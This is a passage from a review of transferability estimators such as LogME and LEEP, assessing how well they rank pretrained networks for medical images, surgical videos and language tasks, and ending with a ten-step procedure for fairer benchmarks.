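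*On dataset transferability in medical image classification* is a broader study, with 15 source datasets, nine network designs, 11 medical targets and more than 20,000 trained models. Existing estimators did not beat simple baselines. The choice of source still mattered, since some public medical datasets, alone or combined, were better sources than ImageNet.

The paper's explanation applies to any score computed on frozen features. A network trained on the target dataset will have the features that best separate the target's classes, so the target would score highest as its own source. In practice, a network first trained on a larger and more varied dataset often ends up better. To correct for this, the team adds a measure of how much the early layers would change during fine-tuning, computed from the gradients of the first two convolutional layers. The team reports that this beat the existing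 estimators, but that was a test of its own method, not an independent one.

Claßen and colleagues tested whether estimators give consistent results when the target's training images are resampled. They used seven estimators and eight medical targets, drawing five random subsets of each target's training images at each of several sizes from 5% to 75%, with class proportions kept the same. The source pool had 12 networks of the same 18-layer design, one trained on ImageNet and 11 on other medical datasets.

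The smallest target was a set of breast ultrasound images, where 5% of the training set is only about 27 images. LogME ranked a network trained on blood cells first on four of the five samples and last on the fifth. LEEP consistently but wrongly ranked it last on all five. The network came third out of 12 when the team fine-tuned the networks on the full training set. Rankings became steadier as the samples grew, and H-score was the least stable overall.

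The third-place ranking is based on AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a network gives a randomly chosen positive example a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can differ sharply from accuracy. Suppose a network gives two diseased patients probabilities of disease of 0.4 and 0.3, and eight healthy patients probabilities below 0.2. Every diseased patient scores higher than every healthy one, so the AUROC is 1. But with the usual cut-off of 0.5, the network classifies everyone as healthy and is 80% accurate.

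Accuracy and AUROC gave different reference rankings on every target, although Claßen and colleagues tuned the networks separately for each. An estimator therefore can't match both rankings. On breast ultrasound, the network trained on colon tissue tied for second by accuracy and came eleventh by AUROC. On chest X-rays, the same network was last by accuracy, at 83.3%, and tied for third by AUROC, at 0.988.

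The reference ranking also changed with the training sample. By AUROC, the blood-cell network ranked third when the team fine-tuned on the whole breast set, but sixth and tenth on two 5% samples. With all the training data, the most accurate network reached 88.5% and four others tied at 85.9%, a difference of four of the 156 test images. The standard error of an accuracy near 86% on that many images is about 2.8 points, so the top five could easily have come out in another order. On the blood-cell target, every source had an AUROC above 0.99, and the ranking depends on differences in the third decimal place.

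Agreement between estimators and references was low for all eight targets, by both measures. Claßen and colleagues attribute this to the medical domain, not to the choice between accuracy and AUROC. They seem right that the choice of metric isn't the cause. But the references were so unstable that even a perfect estimator would have scored badly on the smaller targets. The same estimators also failed on the six similar-sized networks that Singh and colleagues tested without medical images, so medical data can't be the whole explanation.

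None of the seven estimators can identify cases where transfer will do harm. On the three abdominal CT targets, networks that other researchers had trained on the target alone beat every fine-tuned network in the study. The differences were small and the training setups were not identical, but none of the rankings would have led an engineer to consider training without a source.

### Surgical videos, where LogME did well

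LogME has one clear success in medicine. *Analysis of Transferability Estimation Metrics for Surgical Phase Recognition* (Singh, Li and Al Khalil, 2025) tested it on surgical videos, where the task is to identify the phase of the operation shown in each frame. One dataset has 27 videos of chest surgery divided into 13 phases, and the other has hysterectomies divided into seven. The candidates were 15 pretrained networks for the first dataset and 12 for the second, some trained on everyday images and others on surgical video.

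Each score was computed separately on subsets of frames, and the results were combined by taking the average, the minimum or the maximum. With averaging, LogME's weighted Kendall correlation was 0.83 on both datasets. Taking the maximum lowered it to 0.75 on chest surgery and 0.70 on hysterectomies. H-score never exceeded 0.37, and TransRate was around −0.19 in every version.

They then repeated the test with some of the networks removed. On chest surgery, removing the three best networks lowered LogME's correlation to 0.24, and also removing the three worst lowered it to −0.07. On hysterectomies, removing only the best network, which had been trained on a large collection of surgical videos, lowered the correlation from 0.83 to 0.36. With 12 networks, pairs that include the best one make up 38% of the correlation's weight, so ranking that one network correctly can keep the whole correlation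 high.

LogME could therefore separate strong networks from weak ones but could not rank those whose accuracies were within five to seven points of one another. It is still useful for cutting a long list down to a few candidates, but a surgical team could not have used it to choose among the last few.

### Methods that few outsiders have tested

The k-NN study is the main outside test of OTCE. In its own paper, OTCE predicted accuracy on DomainNet better than LEEP and NCE did. In the k-NN study, its average correlation on DomainNet was 0.27, against 0.40 for LEEP and 0.41 for NCE. This comparison is loose because the two tests used different categories and correlation measures. When only the network design varied, OTCE's correlation averaged 0.10 and was negative on five of the 12 targets. It did better when domain and task both changed, scoring 0.58 for accuracy, but simply preferring targets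 with fewer classes scored 0.55.

**Negative conditional entropy (NCE)** has had more independent tests than OTCE, but all of them replace the true source labels with a source model's predictions. None of them covers the original version, in which both tasks label the same inputs.

**OTDD.** Khai Nguyen and colleagues, who were proposing a faster alternative to OTDD, found only modest correlations when they repeated its original experiments on digits and text. The k-NN study did not test OTDD but included a close relative, the earth mover's distance, which reduces each class to its average feature vector and measures the least movement needed to match one dataset's classes to the other's. Closeness by this measure correlated at 0.59 with gain and −0.31 with accuracy when both domain and task changed, and at 0.54 and 0.06 when only the domain changed. Distance between datasets therefore seems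 to indicate how much a source helps, which is also what Alvarez-Melis and Fusi measured, but it predicts final accuracy poorly across targets of different difficulty.

**Representation similarity.** The best outside evidence on RSA is still the test by Bolya and colleagues, who were also proposing an alternative, PARC. They found that RSA's success depended on the design of the target network.

**Language models.** Two small studies tested estimators in language processing in 2022 and 2023. Ding and colleagues report that the studies found numerical scores more reliable than intuition and able to identify good models that people would not have thought of. Intuition is a weak baseline, however, and LogME's own test on language models has the same flaw as the standard image test. Singh and colleagues reprint the results for six of its tasks, and RoBERTa was the best model on all six.

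Four of these tasks involved the same four models: RoBERTa, a smaller copy of it, and two small copies of another model, BERT, the first of which ignores capital letters. Ranking them in that order for every task gives an average weighted Kendall of 0.89, calculated from the reported accuracies, compared with 0.88 for LogME. LogME may well have picked up something real about the models, but this test can't show whether it did or simply favors RoBERTa.

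### A procedure for a fair test

Singh and colleagues end their paper with a checklist for benchmarks. The procedure below combines it with lessons from the other tests.

1. **Fix the question first.** Decide whether the estimator should rank sources for one target or targets for one source, whether the aim is accuracy or gain, and whether accuracy or AUROC defines success. Each choice can change the winner, so it should not come after the results. When ranking targets, give them all the same number of classes.
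2. **Build a pool that poses a real choice.** Include designs from different families but of similar size, and leave out networks that are simply improved versions of others in the pool. Check that different networks win on different targets. If one network wins nearly everywhere, engineers can use that one and need no estimator.
3. **Choose varied targets with room for improvement.** Drop any target on which several networks exceed 99%. Include some datasets that did not come from the web, since earlier work that Singh and colleagues cite found that ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer to web photographs but not to other real-world images.
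4. **Measure the reference more than once.** Tune every network on each target, then repeat the process with other random samples and seeds. The agreement between two such reference rankings shows roughly how well any estimator could do. If two references agree at only 0.5, an estimator that agrees with them at 0.5 is as good as a second full search. Treat networks as tied if their difference is within the noise.
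5. **Compute the estimator on several samples too.** Five random subsets were enough to expose LogME's reversal on the breast images. Report the spread along with the average.
6. **Include the fixed order.** For each target, rank the networks by their average result on all the other targets and use that as the prediction. With 15 targets, the order for each one comes from the other 14, so the baseline never sees the answer. The same rule applies to any estimator with fitted weights, such as OTCE.
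7. **Include nearest neighbours and a linear head.** Both need the same forward passes as LEEP and LogME. An estimator that can't beat them has no practical advantage, however elegant its derivation.
8. **Train on the target alone.** Without this run, nobody can tell whether the best source in the pool is better than no source at all.
9. **Remove the networks one at a time and recompute.** A correlation that collapses when one network leaves the pool mostly reflects that network. Report relative top-1 accuracy as well, since it gives the cost of following the estimator's first choice.
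10. **Count targets, not experiments.** Compare the estimator with each baseline target by target, and report how many targets it wins and by how much. Thousands of overlapping pools drawn from nine targets are still nine targets.
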